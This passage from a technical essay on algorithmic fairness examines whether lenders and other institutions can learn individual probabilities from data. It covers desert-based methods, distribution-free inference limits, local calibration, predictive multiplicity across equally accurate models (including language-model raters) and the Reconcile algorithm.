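Smaller departures from the assumptions cause smaller errors. If the lender in the original example also approved 5 per cent of the undeserving disadvantaged applicants, the estimate of τ₀ would rise from 0.30 to about 0.36. Zhang and colleagues recommend recalculating the results for a range of departures to see how much they depend on each assumption, but someone still has to decide which departures are plausible. In one set of simulations, Zhang and colleagues broke the second assumption by having the decision-maker approve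 10 per cent of the undeserving disadvantaged applicants and refuse 10 per cent of the deserving advantaged ones. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals for the overall rate of unfair decisions then contained the true rate only about 84 per cent of the time.

Even when all three assumptions hold, Y\* may not be what people deserve. Zhang and colleagues note that a coin toss would satisfy the first assumption, so that assumption alone doesn't make Y\* a measure of merit. The second implies that every disadvantaged applicant the lender approved deserved the loan, and that every advantaged applicant it refused did not. The method therefore takes its standard for who deserves a loan from the lender's own decisions. If the lender marks down renters in both groups, the method will rate renters as less deserving, whether or not they repay.

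The features can also carry earlier unfairness into the result. Suppose employers have long refused to hire women for certain jobs, and a bank's file contains years of work experience. The desert rule treats a man and a woman with equal experience alike, but it counts the woman's missing years against her as if they showed what she deserved. Choi and colleagues avoid this by requiring equal shares in every group. Zhang and colleagues do without that requirement because they trust the features. The two methods differ much as "we're all equal" and "what you see is what you get" do.

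Zhang and colleagues applied their rule to a hiring experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with 4,870 fictitious résumés. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. For Z, Zhang and colleagues used the résumé quality, high or low, that the economists had assigned. They estimate that 1.6 per cent of decisions (confidence interval 0.9 to 2.4 per cent) differed from what the applicant deserved, mostly because of discrimination against Black applicants. This discrimination was especially strong in one cluster of applications, almost all for sales representative jobs, where the estimated chance of refusing a deserving Black applicant was about 60 per cent.

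The choice of target strongly affected individual predictions. Zhang and colleagues set each method to call back the same share of applicants overall. Of the applicants with Black-sounding names whom the desert rule would call back, a standard model of the employers' decisions would reject 65 per cent, and a model that ignored race would reject 34 per cent.

The first assumption is unusually safe in this experiment, because the economists assigned the names at random and employers saw only the résumé. A bank's applicants aren't randomly assigned to groups, and its officers may know things that aren't in the file. The third assumption is less safe, even here. Employers never saw the label "high quality", but they did see the extra skills and honours it was based on, and these may have changed how much the name mattered to them. Since the applicants were fictitious, nobody can check the desert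 rule's results against how well they would have done the job.

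## What can data reveal about individual probabilities?

Even if repayment is exactly what a lender should judge people on, and the lender has complete and accurate data on it, that data only shows whether each person repaid or defaulted. The lender still has to estimate each person's probability of repaying. How well it can do this depends mainly on how often two borrowers have the same recorded characteristics.

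### Two worlds with the same data

In one hypothetical world, every applicant has a p\* of 0.5. In another, a random half of the possible records have a p\* of 0 and the other half have a p\* of 1. In each world, a bank lends to n people and notes who repays.

If no two of its borrowers have the same record, the bank can't tell which world it is in. In both worlds, each new borrower is equally likely to repay or default, whatever the earlier borrowers did, so any given list of outcomes is equally probable in both. But a score of 0.5 for everyone is exactly right in the first world and off by 0.5 for everyone in the second.

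The usual measure of accuracy doesn't help. For any score f,

average of (Y − f)² = average of (f − p\*)² + average of p\*(1 − p\*).

The bank can measure the left-hand side, which is 0.25 in both worlds if the model gives everyone a score of 0.5. All of that comes from chance in the first world and from wrong scores in the second. The last term is the same for every model, so data can show which of two models is closer to p\* on average, but not how far either is from it.

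The two worlds produce different data only when records repeat. Among n borrowers there are about n²/2 pairs, and if M records are equally common, each pair matches with probability 1/M. The bank can therefore expect about

n²/(2M)

matching pairs. Forty yes-or-no features allow about 10¹² different records, so a bank with 100,000 borrowers expects 0.005 pairs, which in practice means none. With twenty features there are about 1,000,000 records, and a bank with only 10,000 borrowers expects 50 pairs. In the second world both members of a pair always have the same outcome, while in the first they agree only half the time. If all 50 pairs agreed, the bank could safely rule out the first world.

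The data would still reveal very little about the next applicant. They include only about one per cent of the possible records, so they can show that she is certain to repay or certain to default, but probably not which.

Less extreme worlds are harder to tell apart. If half the records have a p\* of 0.4 and half have 0.6, matching borrowers have the same outcome 52 per cent of the time instead of 50. The bank would need around 2,500 pairs to distinguish that difference from chance, which takes about 71,000 borrowers when there are a million records.

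If many people shared each record, a bank might reasonably dismiss the second world, because it would be strange for half of all records, scattered at random, to guarantee repayment. When every record is unique, the second world is just one in which each person was always going to repay or always going to default, which isn't so strange. The bank would earn the same in either world, because it couldn't pick out the good borrowers in the second, but the difference matters to a borrower who says her score should have been 1. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that no small sample can protect every subset of people, because that would take essentially perfect predictions.

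### Guarantees that hold in every world

A bank that can't find p\* exactly might settle for a range, such as 0.82 to 0.93. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asks how narrow such ranges can be if they must be reliable without any assumptions about the population. The range must contain the next applicant's p\* at least 90 per cent of the time (or some other chosen share), whatever the true probabilities are. This requirement is fairly weak because the 90 per cent is an average over applicants and needn't hold for each one.

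Barber proves that when no record is likely to recur, the range must also contain the applicant's actual outcome, 0 or 1, at least 90 per cent of the time, so it usually has to extend to 0 or 1. If everyone's p\* is 0.5, the average width is at least 0.9. A method that ignores the data can achieve that minimum by reporting "between 0 and 1" nine times in ten and an empty range otherwise. If everyone's p\* is 0.9, the average width is at least 0.5. These limits don't depend on n, so they hold for a billion borrowers as well as for a hundred.

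The proof is a version of the two-worlds argument. We draw a very long list of M people from the real population and write each person's outcome next to their record. In a second world, only the records on this list exist, and each record's true probability is the outcome written beside it. The method has to work in that world too, so its range must contain the written outcome 90 per cent of the time. A bank that draws n borrowers from the list could tell the two worlds apart only if it drew the same entry twice, which happens with probability at most n²/M. We can make this probability as small as we like by making the list longer. The method must therefore behave the same way in the real population, and its range must contain people's outcomes there as well.

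Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study what happens when some records do repeat. They let M be the number of different records needed to cover most of the population, which may be far smaller than the number of possible records, because most combinations of features hardly ever occur. If M is much larger than n², the ranges can't shrink. If it is much smaller, the narrowest possible width is proportional to

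M^(1/4) / n^(1/2).

For a million equally common records, this comes to about 0.32 with 10,000 borrowers and 0.03 with a million, ignoring constants. The formula comes from counting matching pairs. If half the records have a p\* of 0.5 + ε and the other half 0.5 − ε, two borrowers with matching records have the same outcome with probability 0.5 + 2ε². With n²/(2M) pairs, the bank can detect the extra 2ε² only if it is larger than about √(2M)/n, so ε has to be at least about M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). Lee and Barber's proof makes this precise by moving each record's probability up or down at random and showing that the data look almost the same as before, so any range that is valid in both cases must be wide enough to allow for the change. Knowing exactly how common each record is wouldn't help the bank, because its uncertainty is about the outcomes.

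They also describe a method that achieves this width in favourable cases. The bank starts with any guess at everyone's p\*, such as the scores from a model. It uses the repeated records to estimate how wrong the guess is on average, and puts a margin around each score. The ranges are valid even if the guess is very poor, though they will then be wide. The method can work even when M is larger than n and the bank has never seen most applicants' records.

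But the margin is the same for everyone, and the 90 per cent guarantee is still an average over applicants, so the ranges could miss p\* for every member of a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. A bank can use the method to show that most of its scores are close to the true probabilities, but not that any particular applicant's score is.

Requiring a method to work in every conceivable world may be too strict, since a bank only needs one that works in worlds like ours. Lee and Barber say that in practice people may prefer more precise answers, even if the guarantee is weaker in difficult populations. This is reasonable, but someone then has to say which worlds are like ours, and the bank can only partly settle that from its data.

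### Random forecasts

Zhao and colleagues prove their limit on testing ordinary forecasters in a similar way. For any test that a forecaster sometimes passes, they construct a world where every person's outcome is fixed in advance and the forecaster is badly wrong about everyone, yet is still at least as likely to pass. They then show that letting the forecaster make random forecasts can avoid the problem for numerical outcomes.

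Suppose a bank predicts how much of a $10,000 loan each applicant will repay, and one applicant was always going to repay $8,000. If an ordinary forecaster gives her a median of $7,000, she is certain to repay more than the median, when she should have only a 50 per cent chance of doing so. A random forecaster first draws a number r between 0 and 1 and moves its whole forecast up or down accordingly, so her median is sometimes above $8,000 and sometimes below. If each happens half the time, the statement "she has a 50 per cent chance of repaying less than the median" is true of her, and not just of people like her.

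Let h[x, r](y) be the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of y or less. The forecaster is trained to make

h[x, r](y) ≈ r

for nearly everyone, where y is the person's actual outcome. The bank can check this even though it sees each person only once, because the condition concerns the outcome that occurred and not the probabilities behind it. With 10,000 people, the share who fail the check in the sample will, with 95 per cent confidence, exceed the true share by at most about 1.2 percentage points.

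A forecaster can pass the check without looking at anyone's record, by drawing r and announcing an extremely wide bell curve whose centre depends on r. Zhao and colleagues therefore also train their forecasters to be precise, and have to trade precision off against individual calibration. When they predicted neighbourhood crime rates, giving more weight to individual calibration reduced the calibration error in the worst-treated fifth of the data but made the forecasts less precise. In a simulated credit market, the individually calibrated bank did better when customers knew their own creditworthiness and exploited the bank's mistakes, but worse when customers applied at random.

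The merit-based view gains little from these random forecasts. They don't reveal the true distribution of anyone's outcome, and the guarantee disappears if the bank averages many forecasts for the same person to remove the randomness. Two applicants with identical records may get different forecasts, so a rejected applicant can complain about an unlucky draw instead of a model biased against people like her. Zhao and colleagues also leave yes-or-no outcomes to future work, so the method doesn't give a probability of repayment.

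### Enough people with the same record

To learn p\* itself, the bank has to make an assumption, and the mildest is that there are few different records and each is common. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that with a finite set of records, the bank can find valid ranges for every p\* that shrink as the data grow. The bank does this by counting how many people with each record repay.

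The bank needs nearly 400 borrowers with the same record to estimate a probability near 0.5 to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. For a million equally common records, it needs nearly 400 million borrowers. If it keeps only five yes-or-no features, there are 32 possible records, and about 12,000 borrowers are enough.

But deleting features changes what the bank is estimating, as it did for the florist. A bank with short records can learn the true probabilities more easily because they are less specific to each person. If it keeps the long records, it will learn most about people with common combinations of features and least about people with unusual ones.

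### Assuming the right formula

A bank can learn about people with unusual records from everyone else if it assumes a formula that connects them. In logistic regression, the most common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, the formula is

log( p\*(x) / (1 − p\*(x)) ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d.

The bank then has to learn only d + 1 weights instead of a separate probability for every record. As in the linear bandit model, each person's outcome gives information about everyone else's probability. Barber notes that if the formula is correct, the average error is typically of order √(d/n). With twenty features and 10,000 borrowers, that is about 0.045, again ignoring constants. If only k of the features matter, the error is of order √(k log d / n), so it can be small even when the bank records more features than it has borrowers.

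The formula assumes that each feature changes the odds of repayment by the same factor for everyone. Suppose this is false for a bank that records whether applicants own their homes and whether they have ever missed a payment. If outcomes match the true probabilities exactly, fitting a logistic model to the 1,000 people below gives these scores.

| Applicants | Number | True probability | Model's score | Number who repay | Number the model expects |
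|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, never missed a payment | 500 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 430 | 450 |
| Owners, missed a payment | 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 140 | 120 |
| Renters, never missed a payment | 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 80 | 60 |
| Renters, missed a payment | 200 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 20 | 40 |

The model is right on average, since it predicts that 670 people will repay and 670 do. Its predictions also match the number who repay among owners (570), renters (100), people who have never missed a payment (510) and people who have (160). But it is wrong for all four combinations of housing and payment history, and most wrong for renters who have never missed a payment. With a cut-off of 0.75, the bank rejects all 100 of them, although 80 would have repaid. More data of the same kind would produce the same wrong scores with greater confidence.

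Medical statisticians have names for these degrees of success. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, call a model mean-calibrated if its average prediction matches the overall rate. They call it weakly calibrated if its scores are also neither too extreme nor too cautious in general. The bank's model passes both tests. They say strong calibration, which requires the right probability for every combination of features, "occurs only in utopia".

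The bank would see that a score of 0.60 is too low if it checked repayments, since 220 of the 300 people with that score repay. But if it raises all 300 scores to 0.73, the reliable renters still don't get loans. It has to notice that owners and renters with this score repay at different rates, and add a separate weight for renters who have never missed a payment.

That is easy with two features. With twenty there are 190 pairs of features and 1,140 sets of three, and a model with a weight for every combination has about a million weights, one for each possible record. With that many weights, the formula no longer rests on any assumption, and the bank must again count people with identical records. The bank can test any particular combination for which it has enough people, but it can't test every combination.

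### Assuming that similar people have similar probabilities

Instead of a formula, the bank can assume that p\* changes only gradually as people's features change. The usual version is a Lipschitz condition:

|p\*(x) − p\*(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two records and L limits how fast p\* can change. This has the same form as Dwork and colleagues' similarity rule, but it is a claim about the true probabilities and not a demand on the scores.

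The bank can now estimate an applicant's p\* by the repayment rate of her neighbours, the people within some distance h of her. Their probabilities differ from hers by at most L·h. If there are d features, she has roughly n·h^d neighbours, so the error from chance is about 1/√(n·h^d). A small h means too few neighbours, while a large one brings in people who are too different. The best compromise gives an average error of order

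n^(−1/(d+2)).

If the slope of p\* also has no abrupt changes, Barber gives the faster rate n^(−2/(d+4)). Both rates depend heavily on d, the number of features. Suppose people are spread evenly over all combinations of feature values. A neighbourhood that covers a tenth of each feature's range then contains one per cent of the population if there are two features, but only one person in ten billion if there are ten.

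The next table shows how many borrowers these formulas require for an average error of 0.05. The figures leave out constants, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| Number of features | Correct logistic model | p\* changes gradually | p\* and its slope change gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 160,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.3 billion | 720,000 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 4 million billion | 1.3 billion |

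The actual situation may be better than this, because features such as income, rent and savings tend to be correlated. If people's records vary in only three ways, three can replace ten in the formula.

In *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, Liu, Cai and Li (2023) prove that the slower rate applies to estimating each person's quantiles for a numerical outcome, such as the amount that an applicant has a 90 per cent chance of staying below. They also prove that no method can beat this rate under the same assumption. Their procedure first fits any ordinary model and then estimates how its errors vary among neighbours. If the first model captures most of the variation, the errors change more slowly than the outcomes, so L is smaller. With ten features, halving L has the same effect as having 1,024 times as much data.

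Liu and colleagues present this as a positive answer to Zhao and colleagues. They object that Zhao and colleagues' proof uses outcomes that are fixed in advance, although its measure of calibration makes sense only for outcomes that vary continuously. This objection isn't very strong, because Zhao and colleagues point out that the proof would also work for outcomes with a tiny amount of variation. The results differ because Liu and colleagues assume smoothness, which rules out worlds where neighbours' outcomes are unrelated. They show that without this assumption, any method may learn arbitrarily slowly.

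Smoothness can fail in ordinary situations. If a family loses a housing benefit when its income passes a certain limit, its chance of repaying may drop sharply with one more dollar of income. The bank must also decide how to measure distance, such as whether one missed payment separates two people as much as $5,000 of income does. It can't reliably learn from the data how smooth p\* is, either. Lee and Barber explain that a bank can construct ranges that are valid and shrink at the right rate if it knows the degree of smoothness, but not otherwise.

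### Calibration among neighbours

Recent work on local calibration tries to get as close as possible to individual calibration by checking scores among similar people. *Local Calibration* (2021) proposed measuring a model's error around each person, with nearer people counting for more. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, turn this into a formal requirement. For a yes-or-no label, it says that each person's score must be within ε of the weighted repayment rate among her neighbours:

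|f(xᵢ) − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ| ≤ ε for every person i,

where the weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for closer neighbours.

Local calibration is stronger than ordinary calibration, which can group people who have the same score but nothing else in common. It should especially help people with unusual records, because models tend to be worse calibrated for them, as Barbera and colleagues point out. But they also say that the target is the local frequency at a chosen scale, not the true probability. The local frequency approaches the true probability only as the data grow and the neighbourhoods shrink. If half of a woman's neighbours have a p\* of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, her locally calibrated score is about 0.7, which is wrong for all of them.

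Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, work out when it helps to pull neighbours' scores together. For two people i and j, their result implies that

error of i + error of j ≥ |p\*(xᵢ) − p\*(xⱼ)| − |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)|.

If two neighbours get the same score, their errors add up to at least the difference between their true probabilities. Averaging their scores reduces the expected squared error only if their true probabilities differ by less than their errors typically do. Suppose their true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, and their scores are 0.9 and 0.6. Giving both 0.75 cuts each error from 0.10 to 0.05. If the model had instead overestimated both by 0.10, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, averaging would give both 0.85. One error would fall to 0.05, but the other would rise to 0.15, increasing the total squared error. So averaging can correct errors that differ between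 neighbours, but not a bias they share.

Horowitz and Gal trained neural networks with a penalty for giving neighbours different predictions. The penalty improved the log loss, a standard measure of the quality of predicted probabilities, on all eleven of their main benchmarks, which covered images, text and tables. The log loss is lowest on average when the predictions equal the true probabilities, so this is good evidence that the penalty brought the predictions closer to p\* overall, though it doesn't show whose predictions improved.

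The networks also determine who counts as a neighbour, because closeness depends on how a network represents each case internally. If a network hasn't learned to distinguish reliable renters from unreliable ones, it may represent them similarly, and smoothing will then push their scores together.

Other recent methods rely on similar assumptions. *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) picks the number of neighbours separately for each new case by testing which number best predicts set-aside outcomes nearby. This is a sensible way to balance chance variation against differences between neighbours, but it can't detect differences that are unrelated to distance. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) also starts from the result that exact guarantees at each point are impossible without further structure, and assumes a meaningful distance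 and smooth change. A bank that uses any of these methods can tell an applicant how often people near her repaid, but it has to assume that she is like them.

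## How much do equally accurate models disagree about the same person?

The data don't fully determine which assumptions to make, so two analysts can build different models from the same bank's records. The models may be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular applicants, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. This disagreement matters for the merit-based view because an applicant has at most one true probability given her file. If one model gives her 0.3 and another gives her 0.6, their errors total at least 0.3, so at least one score is off by 0.15 or more. Agreement doesn't show that the scores are right, since two models can both give her 0.6 when her true probability is 0.9.

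### Ambiguity and discrepancy

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced the two usual measures of disagreement between models. Both compare a model in use, h₀, with all its rivals, the models of the same type whose error rate is at most ε higher.

ambiguity = the share of people whose prediction at least one rival changes

discrepancy = the largest share of people whose prediction any single rival changes

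Suppose ten people apply for loans, and a bank's model has three rivals.

| Applicant | What happens | Model in use | Rival A | Rival B | Rival C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | repay | repay | repay | repay | repay |
| 3 | repay | repay | repay | repay | default |
| 4 | repay | repay | default | repay | repay |
| 5 | repay | default | default | default | repay |
| 6 | default | repay | default | default | repay |
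| 7 | default | default | default | repay | default |
| 8, 9 and 10 | default | default | default | default | default |

Each of the four models is wrong about two people. Each rival differs from the model in use on two predictions, so discrepancy is 20 per cent. Together, the rivals differ from it on five applicants (3 to 7), so ambiguity is 50 per cent.

Accuracy limits discrepancy because, where two yes-or-no predictions differ, exactly one is wrong, so the differences can't outnumber the two models' combined mistakes. Discrepancy is therefore at most twice the error rate of h₀, plus ε, which is 40 per cent here. Ambiguity can be much higher. In an example from Marx and colleagues, adapted here to loans, 100 people have two yes-or-no features and repay if they have exactly one of them. The four combinations are equally common. A linear rule, which adds up points for each feature, must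 get at least one combination wrong, and four equally accurate rules each get a different one wrong. Any two of these rules give different predictions for 50 people, and everyone gets a wrong prediction from one of the four.

### The first measurements

For each person in eight data sets about American defendants and prisoners, Marx and colleagues then computed the most accurate linear rule that would reverse that person's prediction. They counted the person as affected if this rule's error rate was at most one percentage point above the best rule's. In the COMPAS data on rearrest, where the best rule was wrong 32.7 per cent of the time, ambiguity was 44 per cent and discrepancy 17 per cent. Across the eight data sets, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent.

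These figures come from a deliberate search for models that disagree. When Marx and colleagues compared 1,100 models fitted with ordinary software, ambiguity in the same COMPAS data was only 10 per cent and discrepancy 7 per cent. Yes-or-no predictions can also make a small disagreement look large, since a change in predicted probability from 0.49 to 0.51 may reverse a decision.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) avoided the second problem by comparing the probabilities themselves. It used logistic regression, included competing models whose loss was at most 0.01 higher than the best model's, and counted only changes in probability of at least 20 percentage points.

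| Prediction task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

Almost every apnea patient could get a very different score from some competing model, yet no single competing model changed more than 1.2 per cent of the scores by that much. A model can be changed to suit one person with little loss of accuracy, so ambiguity can be high even if two particular models disagree about few people. High ambiguity means that average accuracy hardly constrains any one person's score. In the COMPAS data, 98 per cent of Hispanic defendants were affected, compared with 49 per cent of white and 39 per cent of black defendants. Fewer than 10 per cent of people whose record occurred more than 20 times were affected, as one would expect if repeated records are what establish a probability.

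A defendant may care less about what a search could find than about whether he was unlucky in the data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, kept the method fixed and trained 101 models, each on a different random resample of the same training data. They measured the chance that two of these models agree about a person, which they call self-consistency:

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)),

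where B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers that predict 0 and 1. Self-consistency is 1 if the models are unanimous and about 0.5 if they split evenly.

They tested this on the COMPAS data with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. About half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, so the models were split almost evenly. Models trained on census data to predict income agreed with each other far more often, and most people had a self-consistency above 0.9.

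Inconsistent predictions also tend to be inaccurate. In the income data, Cooper and colleagues found an error rate close to 40 per cent for people with a self-consistency below 0.75, and 8 per cent for everyone else. But self-consistency is calculated without using outcomes, and they point out that models can be perfectly consistent and wrong.

### Newer evidence points both ways

The best recent evidence of agreement comes from Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, assembled records of about 17,500 releases and built 78 simple scoring rules of nearly equal accuracy. The rules assigned quite different points to the same features, but two rules picked at random agreed on 91 per cent of the 1,881 people released in 2019, and all 78 agreed on nearly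 70 per cent. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo think one reason for the agreement may be that they kept only rules with similar error rates across groups and never let a worse record lower a risk score.

Their results also show that agreement between models is weak evidence that a prediction is right. Scoring rules of this type were right about only 65 per cent of the people released in 2019. If all 78 were about that accurate, two picked at random would disagree about only 9 per cent of people, but both would be wrong about some 31 per cent.

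Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest of the 78 scores, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. This raised accuracy to 71 per cent, mainly because most people don't reoffend. The tool then flagged 28 per cent of non-reoffenders, down from 43, but missed 31 per cent of reoffenders, up from 17. The lowest of many scores will usually underestimate p\*, so the argument for the policy depends on who should bear the risk of error when the scores are uncertain.

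*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) found much more disagreement in admissions to a selective college. Two models with similar overall results put 73.2 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, with an average gap of 1.49 tenths. The contrast with Catalonia is partly due to measurement, because ten bands reveal small differences that a single cut-off hides. A court that divided the Catalan scores into ten bands would probably see more disagreement too.

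Models can disagree less about the same person when they are more accurate. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examined neural networks that classify medical images, such as X-rays and breast ultrasounds. Equally good networks gave some patients conflicting results, but larger networks conflicted less when the extra size made them more accurate. This is consistent with the limit on discrepancy, which falls as the error rate falls.

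*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report how well they perform for specific individuals, and recommends predictive multiplicity as the measure. Such a report could show an applicant that her score depends on an arbitrary choice of model, but agreement among the models wouldn't show that they were right about her.

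### Language models that rate people

An employer or clinic that asks a language model to rate people may have no outcome data to fit it to, but it still has to choose a model, word the request and turn the answer into a score. Each choice can change the result. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 open models with different wordings and scoring methods to make 880 raters, and applied each one to 189 interviews. The benchmark was each participant's own answers to a standard depression questionnaire.

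Of the 880 raters, 540 ranked people reasonably well, meaning they had at least a 70 per cent chance of scoring someone above the questionnaire's threshold higher than someone below it. Yet two randomly chosen raters from this group disagreed on 40 per cent of participants, mostly because they differed in how readily they flagged people. In typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people about equally well, but Qwen would flag 24 per cent of people and Mistral 80 per cent. Even reversing the order of the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", shifted the share flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

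A clinic can correct much of this with a few known results. When Lin used 40 participants' questionnaire scores to reset each rater's threshold, average accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent and disagreement fell from 40 to 20 per cent. Resetting thresholds can't remove the remaining disagreement, which was about which people to flag. Lin also took the raters with the finest-grained scores and had each one flag the same number of people. These raters disagreed with one another on 18 per cent of participants and with the questionnaire on 24 per cent, so they shared some of their errors.

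Hiring studies show a similar pattern. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), language models agreed strongly about which candidates were better, but the models' average scores ranged from 2.42 to 4.40. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that suitable cut-offs for résumé scores ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100, depending on the model, so a score of 60 could lead to an interview with one model and a rejection with another. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models reached different final judgments on 39 per cent of résumés.

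*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models from the same company tended to make similar errors when rating résumés. An employer who asks several such models and trusts them when they agree may therefore do little better than one who asks a single model.

### Using the disagreement to improve both models

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, reply that nobody has to settle for two equally accurate models that differ widely, because the disagreement itself shows where at least one of them is wrong. Their algorithm, Reconcile, needs a gap ε between scores that the bank will tolerate and a share α of people. It then works as follows:

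1. Find everyone whose two scores differ by more than ε. If they make up less than a share α of the population, stop.
2. Divide these people into those who get the higher score from the first model and those who get it from the second.
3. In each set, compare each model's average score with the share of people who actually repaid.
4. Pick the worst failure, measured by the size of the set times the squared error. Shift that model's scores on that set so that their average is right, and return to step 1.

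The thousand borrowers in the logistic regression example differ in whether they own their homes and whether they have ever missed a payment. One model uses only payment history and the other uses only home ownership. Each model's scores are correct given the one fact it uses, but the bank has both facts on file. By coincidence, the two models have the same mean squared error, 0.1725. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the scores change as follows.

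| Borrowers | Number | True probability | Payment model, before and after | Housing model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, never missed a payment | 500 | 0.86 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| Owners, missed a payment | 200 | 0.70 | 0.40, 0.70 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| Renters, never missed a payment | 100 | 0.80 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.33, 0.80 |
| Renters, missed a payment | 200 | 0.10 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.33, 0.33 |

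At first the models differ by more than 0.2 on 300 people. The payment model gives the higher score to 100 of them, the reliable renters, 80 of whom repay. Its average score for these renters is 0.85, which is nearly right, while the housing model's is 0.33, an error of 0.47. Weighted by the renters' share of the population, the squared error is 0.1 × 0.47² ≈ 0.022. The next largest weighted error is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018, from the payment model's error of 0.30 on the 200 owners who have missed a payment. So the first round raises the housing model's score for reliable renters to 0.80, which lowers that model's mean squared error to about 0.151. The second round raises the payment model's score for the 200 owners to 0.70. The models no longer differ by more than 0.2 on anyone, so the algorithm stops.

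It always stops, because every round makes one model more accurate. At least one of the two sets contains a share α/2 of the population or more. The models' averages on that set differ by at least ε, so one of them is wrong by at least ε/2. Correcting it lowers that model's mean squared error by at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8, or half of that after the algorithm rounds its corrections. Since squared errors can't fall below zero, the number of rounds T satisfies

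T ≤ 16(B₁ + B₂) / (αε²),

where B₁ and B₂ are the models' initial mean squared errors. For the two models above the limit is 2,760 rounds, though two were enough.

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the algorithm 4,517 times on five common data sets with the same ε and α. It stopped after one to seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256 rounds. The disagreement nearly always fell to zero for people whose data the algorithm hadn't used.

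In theory, Reconcile needs fresh data on the order of 1/(α³ε²) people to leave at most a tenth of people in dispute. That is 200,000 at these settings, ignoring constants and logarithms, and it doesn't depend on how many features the bank records. Estimating everyone's p\* with ten features could take billions of borrowers, even if p\* changes smoothly. Reconcile needs far fewer because it only measures averages over large sets of people.

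### Why agreement is not truth

The same example shows two problems that Reconcile doesn't fix. The 200 renters who have missed a payment have a true probability of 0.10, but the models give them 0.40 and 0.33. The algorithm never tests these scores because they are close to each other. With a cut-off of 0.75, the payment model also still rejects all 200 owners who have missed a payment, while the housing model accepts them. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) gives another case in which reconciling the probabilities doesn't reconcile the decisions, and extends the method to do both.

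Averages over the disputed people can also hide differences among them. In the example with four linear rules, the rule that fails on people with both features and the rule that fails on people with only the first disagree about 50 people. The first rule predicts that all 50 will repay and the second that none will, and 25 do. Reconcile moves both models to 0.5 for all 50, although the features on file perfectly separate the 25 who are certain to repay from the 25 who are certain to default.

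Sometimes no data can reveal such differences, as in the earlier example of two worlds that produce the same outcomes. Roth and colleagues accept this and promise only that the models will agree. Each correction brings a model closer to p\* on average, but the corrections stop once the models agree, even if they are still far from p\*.

When several models are reconciled one after another, the order also affects the result. Behzad and colleagues combined a set of models this way, and on one data set the mean squared error of the result was 0.146 with one order and 0.155 with another. In their test with numerical outcomes, averaging the models' predictions worked better than reconciling them.

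They also prove that if one model is accurate for a minority group, reconciling it with a worse model will make the worse one nearly as accurate for that group. But the proof covers only groups whose share of the population is at least

√(4ε + 3α).

At the settings used in the experiments, the theorem applies only to groups that make up at least 97 per cent of the population, so it protects no minority. Even with ε and α both at 0.01, a group would have to make up at least 26 per cent.

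Some people may still get two very different scores after reconciliation. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, Kasey, who gets little comfort from hearing that the models agree about 99 per cent of the population. They reply that such people are few enough that an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever score is better for them. This is a reasonable way to treat Kasey, but it can't help someone whom both models misjudge in the same way. Roth and colleagues offer a different remedy for her. Anyone may contest a model by naming a group of people, and the model changes if the group is large enough and its average score is far from its actual rate. The bank would discover its mistake about the unreliable renters once somebody named them.

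## Which weaker guarantees can be achieved and checked?

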